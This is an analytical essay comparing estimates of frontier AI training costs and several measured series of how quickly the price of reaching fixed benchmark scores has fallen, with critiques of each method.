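OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and did not disclose its size or training data. Epoch AI estimated the training cost from the data centre, a Microsoft site in Arizona, partly using satellite images. The low and high values of the estimate are the 10th and 90th percentiles.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
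| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The middle column is the geometric mean of the other two, and the last row is the product of the three above it. The three guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, the range for the cost narrows to between about $205 million and $750 million. The calculation leaves out utilisation because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

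At 40% utilisation, the middle column implies that GPT-4.5 took 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of that, based on the model's benchmark scores. Even the low column with 30% utilisation gives 9.2 × 10²⁵. The hardware estimate is probably closer, since Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the number of operations. GPT-4.5 may have scored lower for its compute than the models used to draw the curves relating scores to compute. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 took about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4.

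GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no figure for GPT-5 but explains the drop with a hypothetical example. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's main training stage and $2 million on post-training. With the reinforcement learning methods that arrived in late 2024, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of main training up to the same performance. The total training bill would fall from $202 million to $22 million, or by about a factor of nine. Epoch AI warns that the saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Higher inference costs also offset part of the saving, because such a model writes many thinking tokens each time someone uses it.

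The same article estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. This does not fit well with the $200 million in the article's example, though both figures are within the range above.

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in an overview that includes data from July 2026. It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest known run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Developers may have spent their money on post-training smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or they may have trained much larger models and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the compute. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

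### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

Developing a model can cost more even when its final training run costs less. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending, or about $480 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

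The $5 billion is partly a guess. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. With four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share would be 12%. The reports also rely on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

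OpenAI's electricity use provides a rough check on its reported spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from the power figures that OpenAI had the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The spending figures imply 506,000, about a third more. For the end of 2025, the two methods agree to within about 6%.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the models' training FLOP to estimate the cost of each company's final training runs, which made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because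 the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent most of the money on something other than final training runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as the others'. The evidence is weaker for the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu sensibly conclude little from three companies.

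If DeepSeek's final runs used a similar share of its research compute, between 10% and 23%, then total R&D compute for V3, including the final run, would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This estimate extrapolates from other companies, and DeepSeek has not published the real number.

### What counts as training

Two accountants with full access to a company's records could produce very different training bills, partly because of reinforcement learning. Chips are less busy when a model is writing answers than during ordinary training, so each operation costs more, and reinforcement learning can add a lot to the bill even when it accounts for little of the model's FLOP. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix, which would change the cost of that stage about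 threefold.

It is harder to decide how to count the compute behind synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model trained mainly to write text for it. The same question arises with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used an early R1 model this way in V3's post-training, and its cost table has no line for training that model. If the stronger model belongs to a competitor, the competitor has paid to train it. Anthropic, for example, has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

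R&D spending includes the cost of failed runs, but figures for the final run exclude it. A developer that abandons a run halfway and starts again may have paid for one and a half runs, but its figure for the final run will accurately cover only one.

Reused base models have the opposite effect because they can be counted several times. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for every model built on it, which is the natural choice when estimating the compute R1 required. Denain and Wu count each base model once when they add up a company's spending, because the company paid for it once.

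### What developers must report in the EU

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards that total, as well as the main training stage. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

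Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy use, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office or a national regulator on request. Open-weight models below the threshold are exempt. On the figures above, that would include DeepSeek-V3, which is at a third of the threshold.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The European Commission can now ask developers how much compute they used. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but not their compute, and it does not require developers to report what training cost in money.

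## Epoch AI's series of list prices at fixed benchmark scores

Providers publish what they charge for using a model, but outsiders usually have to estimate what it cost to train. In 2025, Epoch AI combined these list prices with benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of reaching a given score falls. The data run from November 2021 to February 2025 and cover six benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by asking people to choose between their answers.

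### From price pages to a yearly rate

The series needs a single price for each model, so it has to combine the input and output rates. Epoch AI uses the formula of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, which assumes three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

GPT-4's prices of $30 for input and $60 for output give a weighted average of $37.50 per million tokens. Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gives $0.175. For open-weight models, the series uses the median price across the companies that sell access.

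Epoch AI used each record score on a benchmark as a threshold. For each threshold, it went through the models in order of release and kept only those that reached the threshold and cost less than every earlier model that had done so. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining prices, which assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every month. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. Epoch AI did not fit a line for thresholds with fewer than four models, because the data were too sparse.

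GPT-4 answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. These are the models that successively made that score cheaper:

| Date | Model | Score | Blended price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
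| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi-4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line falls by a factor of about 40 a year, the example Epoch AI puts first in its summary. The actual price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or by a factor of 27 a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts above the first price and ends below the last one.

The price also fell unevenly. It dropped twelvefold in one week, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, and 46-fold in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Over the next seven months it fell by one cent. A forecast that spread "40 times a year" evenly, at a little over a quarter off each month, would have been badly wrong for most of the period.

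### Why the rates run from 9 to 900

Twenty-one thresholds had enough models for a fit, and the median rate is 50 times a year.

The slowest fall, by a factor of 9 a year, is in the price of matching the 71% that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on HumanEval in June 2023. GPT-4 had scored 67% on the same benchmark three months earlier, and the fitted prices for that level fall by a factor of about 37 a year. The difference comes mainly from what OpenAI happened to charge for the first model to reach each level, which was $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. From then on, mostly the same models made both scores cheaper, and the two series end at 10 and 12 cents.

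The fastest price fall is on GPQA Diamond, which has four thresholds. The rates for 50% and 56% below are calculated from Epoch AI's published fitted prices.

| Threshold | Period | Models | First and last price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (GPT-4) | March 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $37.50, $0.12 | 40 times |
| 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | November 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $15.00, $0.12 | 46 times |
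| 53% (GPT-4o) | May to December 2024 | 4 | $7.50, $0.12 | 900 times |
| 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | June 2024 to February 2025 | 4 | $6.00, $0.18 | 250 times |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 53% increases the estimated rate of price decline from 46-fold to 900-fold a year. Both series end with Phi-4 at 12 cents, but the 53% series starts six months later and has only four models. The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation. The price of a 53% score fell 62-fold in seven months, and the fitted line would reach roughly 900-fold if it continued for twelve.

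Phi-4 also scored exactly 53%, on a benchmark where Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores at around 3 percentage points. At 52%, it would have dropped out of the series. The next cheaper models to qualify were DeepSeek-V3 in late December, at $0.48, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February, at $0.18. Fitting the line to those instead gives a price decline of about 150 times a year, roughly a sixth of the most quoted figure in the series.

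Prices could not have kept falling 900-fold a year. One year at that rate would take GPT-4o's $7.50 per million tokens to less than a cent, about an eighth of the lowest price in the data. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU had the largest total fall, roughly 860-fold, from $60 to 7 cents. That took almost three years, at a fitted rate of 12-fold a year.

Epoch AI found that the fastest trends all began after January 2024. Without the earlier data, the median price decline rises from a factor of 50 to a factor of 200 per year, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that prices had begun to fall faster. Some of this increase may come from the rule that a level needs four models to be included. A level first reached in mid-2024 could enter the series only if three successively cheaper models matched it by February 2025, so recent levels whose price fell slowly are missing. Rates also rose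 overall for levels reached before 2024, and the rule is a weaker explanation for that rise. GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond was an exception, as its price fell by a factor of only about 25 per year from February 2024 onwards.

The cheap models also may not have been as good as the expensive ones whose scores they matched. Developers can train on a benchmark's questions by accident, or use what they know about the benchmark to guide training. Epoch AI thinks the second practice has become more common since 2024, when the fastest price declines began. If small models do better on tests than in use, the price of a capability would appear to fall faster than it did.

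Epoch AI did not design the series to explain why prices fell, but it mentions smaller models and cheaper hardware as known causes. It found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins contributed.

### Two simpler series

The best-known earlier estimate is that prices fall tenfold each year. It comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm a16z that tracks the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. The article covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama models, using old prices from the Internet Archive and an unweighted average of input and output prices. In November 2021, only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached it at 6 cents, a thousandth of the price. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, a rate of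 12-fold a year.

These rates are well below the median of 50, but the methods give similar results on MMLU. Epoch AI's fitted price line falls by a factor of 12 a year at GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 and by a factor of 16 a year at GPT-4's score of 86. The higher median comes from other benchmarks and from levels that models first reached in late 2023 or 2024. MMLU was the oldest and most widely used of these tests, and Appenzeller warns that developers could easily have trained on it, deliberately or not.

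Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) gives the most widely repeated figure, a fall of more than 280-fold "in approximately 18 months". The price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8% fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Those dates are about 22 months apart, so the price fell by a factor of 21 a year, not the 43 a year that 18 months would imply. The two prices are also the first and last entries for the same threshold in Epoch AI's table, where the fitted rate is a factor of 16 a year. The AI Index figure is therefore a restatement of one of the 21 trends, not separate evidence.

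### List prices and the cost of a test

All three series use list prices because anyone can check them. Providers publish their rates, often with effective dates, and the Internet Archive keeps copies of old pages. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* still gives rates for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024. Usually only the customer and the provider know what that customer pays after discounts, and only the provider knows what it costs to serve them. An outsider would have almost no data for reconstructing either figure for 2022.

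List prices can fall faster than task costs. Epoch AI checked this for six trends by using its own test records, which include token counts, to calculate what each benchmark run cost. Run costs fell at similar rates to token prices. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a run fell by a factor of 200 per year and the price per token by a factor of 400, so the models that reached this score used about twice as many tokens after a year. The corresponding halving times are 1.6 and 1.4 months, a small difference compared with the uncertainty from the choice of threshold. The published price table implies a factor of only about 250 per year for the same level, so the check probably used a somewhat different set of models.

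The check is reassuring only for models that answer without long reasoning, because Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the series. Reasoning models use extra tokens to think, so including them at their price per token would have made high scores look cheaper than they were. Excluding them was a sensible way to keep the comparison fair in early 2025. But the leading models now reason before they answer, so nobody can extend the series to the present by adding new rows.

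Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* described the result more loosely, as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In February 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the series "isn't ideal evidence" for how fast the cost of a capability falls, because it omits reasoning models, does not cover tasks where longer outputs are useful, and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. The newer estimate is a fall of "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year, close to what MIT researchers found from the cost of running whole benchmarks.

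Epoch AI also thinks even this slower decline could weaken. Much of it comes from distillation into smaller models, and there is probably a size below which a model cannot have strong general abilities, however well it is trained. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of a given level of capability may have fallen less than measured for buyers with other kinds of work.

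### List prices at the end of 2026

Since 2024, the price of the best models has mostly gone up. The table uses the same 3:1 blend. The 2024 prices come from the data behind the series. The 2026 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list from earlier in the autumn, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| | Autumn 2024 | Price | Late 2026 | Price | Change |
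|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top | GPT-4o | $4.38 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.00 | up 3.7-fold |
| Anthropic, top | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.00 | up 2.7-fold |
| Google, top | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | Gemini 4 Argon | $8.00 | up 3.7-fold |
| OpenAI, cheap | GPT-4o mini | $0.26 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | down 1.3-fold |
| Anthropic, cheap | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1.60 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.20 | down 8-fold |
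| Google, cheap | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $3.00 | up 23-fold |

The Google prices are the standard ones, without the temporary offers that halved them for part of the autumn. The Haiku price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer prompts cost five times as much.

The starting point matters here too. The 2024 column leaves out reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 was already on sale that autumn at $60 per million output tokens, which Appenzeller noted was GPT-3's launch price. Anthropic charges $15 for input and $75 for output for the older Claude Opus 4.1, nearly twice its price for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's top blended price fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 to less than $5 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then rose to $20 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure vendor, Astra arrived in September 2026 at double the list price of the previous flagship.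 OpenAI then cut the price by a fifth with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces an identical cut, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40. These prices show no steady trend. Companies seem to charge what buyers will pay for the best model at the time.

Prices in the middle of the range have recently fallen. An OpenAI rate table lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, half the prices it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol.

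Output prices have also fallen less than input prices. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the input price fell from $30 to $8 and the output price from $60 to $40, so output went from twice the price of input to five times. The 3:1 blend gives output a fairly small weight, so it understates the price for buyers whose models reason at length.

The lowest price in the range, 20 cents, is no lower than what the cheapest models cost two years ago. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost 7 cents in October 2024. The models that now cost 20 cents are much better, but a buyer who needs only GPT-4's level from 2023 gains little from that. A fixed-score series therefore tends to flatten once the cheapest models on the market reach that score, because the price then has little room to fall.

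Cheap models can also become more expensive. Google's Flash models have kept their name while their price rose from cents to dollars, and even the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a blended price of 85 cents. DeepSeek first sold V4-Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, or 17.5 cents blended. DeepSeek's later price list, *Models & Pricing*, gives a lowest rate of $0.22 and $0.66, or 33 cents blended, and that rate doubles at busy times of day. The 2025 series would not record such a rise because its method keeps only new lows. The old price would remain listed as the cost of that score after buyers could no longer get it.

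Fixed levels of capability may still be getting cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, 60% less than Fable 5.1, and it beats Fable 5.1 on all but one test in Anthropic's comparison. On that test, the two are nearly level on one measure and Opus 5.5 is ahead on the other. But nearly all those scores come from models running at their highest effort setting, and the comparison does not include token counts. If Opus 5.5 needed two and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 to reach its scores, the two would cost the same to run.

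## MIT's series of the cost of running a benchmark

A list price doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, measures the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their prices. This includes thinking tokens, so the series can cover the reasoning models that Epoch AI left out of its own series. The token counts come from Epoch AI's test records. The prices come from Artificial Analysis pages that the Internet Archive saved from April 2024 onwards, and the series ends in November 2025.

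The series covers three benchmarks: a mock AIME (a hard American school mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. When several companies sell access to the same model, Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price and add a data point each time it changes. GPQA Diamond has 138 data points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models.

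The MIT series excludes prices of zero, which are mostly promotions, and price rises, which mostly happen when a cheap host stops serving an old model. Excluding the rises is debatable, because anyone who relied on the cheap host does pay more afterwards, and leaving them out makes prices appear to fall faster.

Much of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified comes from cached tokens, which are text that the provider has already processed and charges less to read again. Old cache prices aren't available, so the series uses recent ones throughout.

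### One line through all the scores

Epoch AI fitted a separate line for each score. Gundlach and colleagues fit one equation per benchmark:

log(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. With natural logarithms and time in years, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

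The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. A rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. Someone who cares only about score and cost would choose a frontier model.

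| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. The SWE-bench interval extends below 1, so those data are compatible with no fall. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the regression treats its errors as independent even though a model whose price changed three times appears three times with the same score and token count.

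According to the paper's summary, including all models slows the fall in cost by almost a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed or abilities the benchmark does not test.

The equation also uses one rate of decline for every score, although the actual rate varied between scores. When the researchers divided GPQA Diamond into bands of scores and followed the cheapest models in each, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, halving about every two and a half months and every sixteen months respectively. The average of 5.3 describes neither band well. Between 40% and 60%, the price dropped so suddenly that no line fits.

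### Why the rates are lower than Epoch AI's

The median decline in Epoch AI's series was 50-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a much slower decline: they count tokens, they start in April 2024 and so miss the first years of the market, and they use almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens matters mainly for reasoning models. For models that answer without long reasoning, Epoch AI found in its own check that the cost of a run fell about as fast as token prices.

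The effect of the start date depends on the score. By April 2024 the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had already fallen 75-fold, which probably explains much of the 1.7 in the lowest band. But Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 for the levels it could track, so a later start should, if anything, have raised the rate at higher scores.

Using more models makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, whereas in Epoch AI's series a single model that scored exactly 53% could change a rate sixfold. The pooled equation also averages the slow falls in cost at low scores with the fast ones at high scores, which may matter as much as any reason the paper gives. In the top band, where the researchers follow record lows much as Epoch AI did, their figure of 31 is not far from Epoch AI's median.

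### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because models need less computation, or because sellers accept lower profit margins. In an earlier post that used prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that the cause matters for forecasts because competition stops lowering prices once they reach cost, while technical progress could continue for longer.

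They make this split by assuming that competition keeps open-weight prices close to the cost of running the models, so that a fall in those prices reflects technology. They then divide the fall by the yearly improvement in hardware to get the part due to algorithms. They read the remaining gap between open-weight models and all models as partly a sign of competition.

| Yearly factor, frontier models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
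|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Gap (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.15 | 2.5 |

MIT's main result is that better algorithms make a fixed score about three times cheaper to reach each year. The estimates from the two benchmarks are close, but this could be luck, because the 90% interval is 1.54 to 6.75 for GPQA Diamond and about as wide for the mock AIME.

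Tadepalli uses the GPQA Diamond figure because it is the closest available measure of how fast inference becomes more efficient, but cautions that it comes from "a sliver of open models" over a short time. Tadepalli gives it half the weight in the average, with three training-side rates sharing the rest. The caution is justified because the estimate uses only 35 data points. Its interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score could fall anywhere from less than fourfold to about 300-fold in three years. The interval also assumes that open-weight prices track costs and that the hardware figure is right.

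A reader of the earlier post questioned whether the lowest price for an open-weight model equals the cost of serving one more request. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices for a fast service, which costs more per token, and hoped that picking the cheapest host would reduce the problem. Hosts can also sell below cost to win customers, and a host with more traffic can serve more users each time its chips read the model's parameters, which lowers its cost per token. If open-weight models became more popular over the period, some of the "algorithmic" gain may come from fuller use of the chips.

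The earlier post is a useful cross-check because it priced old and new models at roughly the same date in 2025, so all of them ran on current hardware and needed no hardware correction. In a regression on open-weight models, the price of a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, close to the later result. But tracking the cheapest open-weight models in each score band gave factors of 7 to 28 a year, with an average of about 12. The choice of method changes the estimate more than the hardware correction does.

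To remove the effect of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. That would mean dividing by 1.3, but they treat it as a 30% fall in cost and divide by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. The error is small compared with the width of the interval, and 1.43 may even be closer to the truth, because cheaper and faster chips accounted for a factor of 11 to 13 over seven years in the re-runs of GPT-2, or about 1.4 a year.

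In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) attributes −0.9% of the fall in costs to hardware and the rest to software and design. A negative contribution would mean that chips became slightly worse value, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

The result depends heavily on the frontier. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware correction the factor is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse. More likely, many open-weight models were not built to score well on science questions at low cost. If so, the 3.2 figure measures progress among the models that happened to suit the test, and a buyer with different work may have gained less.

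The paper also cites as support a measurement by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to the 1.7 in the lowest band of scores than to the headline 3.

The gap may not measure competition. On GPQA Diamond it is a factor of 1.15, and the two intervals behind it overlap almost completely, so the data show no clear effect there. On the mock AIME it is a factor of 2.5. Thinner margins should lower a model's cost by the same proportion on both tests, because its price per token is the same on each. The frontier contains somewhat different models on each benchmark, but a gap that varies this much looks more like noise, or like closed developers improving faster at mathematics, than like an effect of competition.

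The timing is better evidence. The sudden drop between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond appears among closed models but not open-weight ones. Du, using 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, finds the sharpest break in the trend at 1 May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. Du interprets the break as the point where competition took over from technology in driving prices down. The statistical support is weaker than it looks, because Du tested many dates and reported the one with the strongest break. GPT-4o was also a new model that may have cost OpenAI much less to run than GPT-4, so its lower price does not prove that OpenAI accepted a thinner margin.

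The split's "algorithms" category is broader than the word suggests. It includes storing a model's parameters with fewer digits and scheduling requests better, neither of which necessarily reduces the number of operations. It also includes the savings from training a small model for longer, which requires extra training compute.

### Other ways to measure the same fall

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) tracks the average cost of a correct answer. For each problem, it takes the lowest cost among the available models and a paid human expert, then averages these costs over all the problems. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. At those rates, it would fall by factors of about 25 and 3.2 per year.

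Including the human expert makes this quite different from the price of reaching a fixed score. With an expert available, a correct AIME answer cost $14.01 on average using GPT-4o and $2.03 using OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of that $2.03 presumably pays the expert for the problems o3-mini cannot solve, so the average falls mainly when models solve more problems and changes little when tokens get cheaper. The fitted curve also levels off at a floor, and the halving time applies only to the part of the cost above it, so the total cost falls more slowly than the yearly factors imply.

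Erol and colleagues calculated how much each kind of model reduced the final cost, which suggests where the savings came from. Reasoning models cut it by 81% on the AIME, and small, cheap models cut it by 94% on two-digit addition. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model, a common way to raise scores, did not reduce the cost on any of the six tests.

Costs fell much faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and revise it after feedback. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year. The cost of matching GPT-4's score fell from about 60 cents a task to 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B. The halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months depending on how one fits the line, which means a yearly drop of between about 150-fold and 33-fold. On Aider Polyglot,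 a set of 225 programming exercises, the halving time is about 1.4 months.

Both of these results use the full cost of the task, including all its tokens, so counting tokens can't be the main reason that the MIT rates are lower. Like Epoch AI's series, the WeirdML figures follow the cheapest model for each score from the moment some model first reached it. This method seems to produce high rates whether or not one counts tokens. The WeirdML data also use summer 2025 prices for earlier dates, which could make open-weight models look cheaper in the past than they were.

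Epoch AI has since produced its own run-cost series. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each date, the estimate uses the cheapest way to reach the score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Many models can reason for a shorter or longer time, so a series that tests each model at only one setting may not include the cheapest option.

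The example that accompanies this estimate, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), shows a much faster fall in cost than the average. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at about 725-fold. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

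*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is at the other extreme. It uses a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers, combining 64 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimating how the list price per token changes at a fixed point on that scale. The price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The whole fall happened in 2025, half of it in two months when new models arrived.

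The index averages over all the models on sale, including expensive ones that a careful buyer would avoid. But even for the cheapest models above a given level, the price per token fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task, but could not establish whether it had fallen or risen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's newer series, so they can't be used to test that series' result.

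In one of Zhu's checks, six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed patterns consistent with training on the test questions. Removing these benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it reduced the yearly fall from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.5. In the version Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. If contamination makes newer models look better than they are, a fixed-score series that relies on one benchmark at a time could overstate the fall by a similar amount.

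Du's price tiers also give slow rates, but they don't hold capability fixed, so an economy model of 2026 counts as the same product as a much weaker one of 2023. List prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models, 1.55 years among mid-range models and 3.59 years among flagships. The flagship figure means little, because the exponential curve explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The tiers are also defined by price, with anything below 50 cents per million input tokens counted as economy. A model whose price falls far enough moves to a lower tier, which hides part of the fall.

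| Source | What it follows | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a run, GPQA Diamond frontier | 5.3 times | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a run, mock AIME frontier | 11.7 times | 3.4 months |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer, MATH-500 | 25 times | 2.6 months |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of a correct answer, 2024 AIME | 3.2 times | 7.1 months |
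| WeirdML | Cost of a task at a fixed score | 64 times | 2 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest route to a score, five benchmarks | 13 times | 3.2 months |
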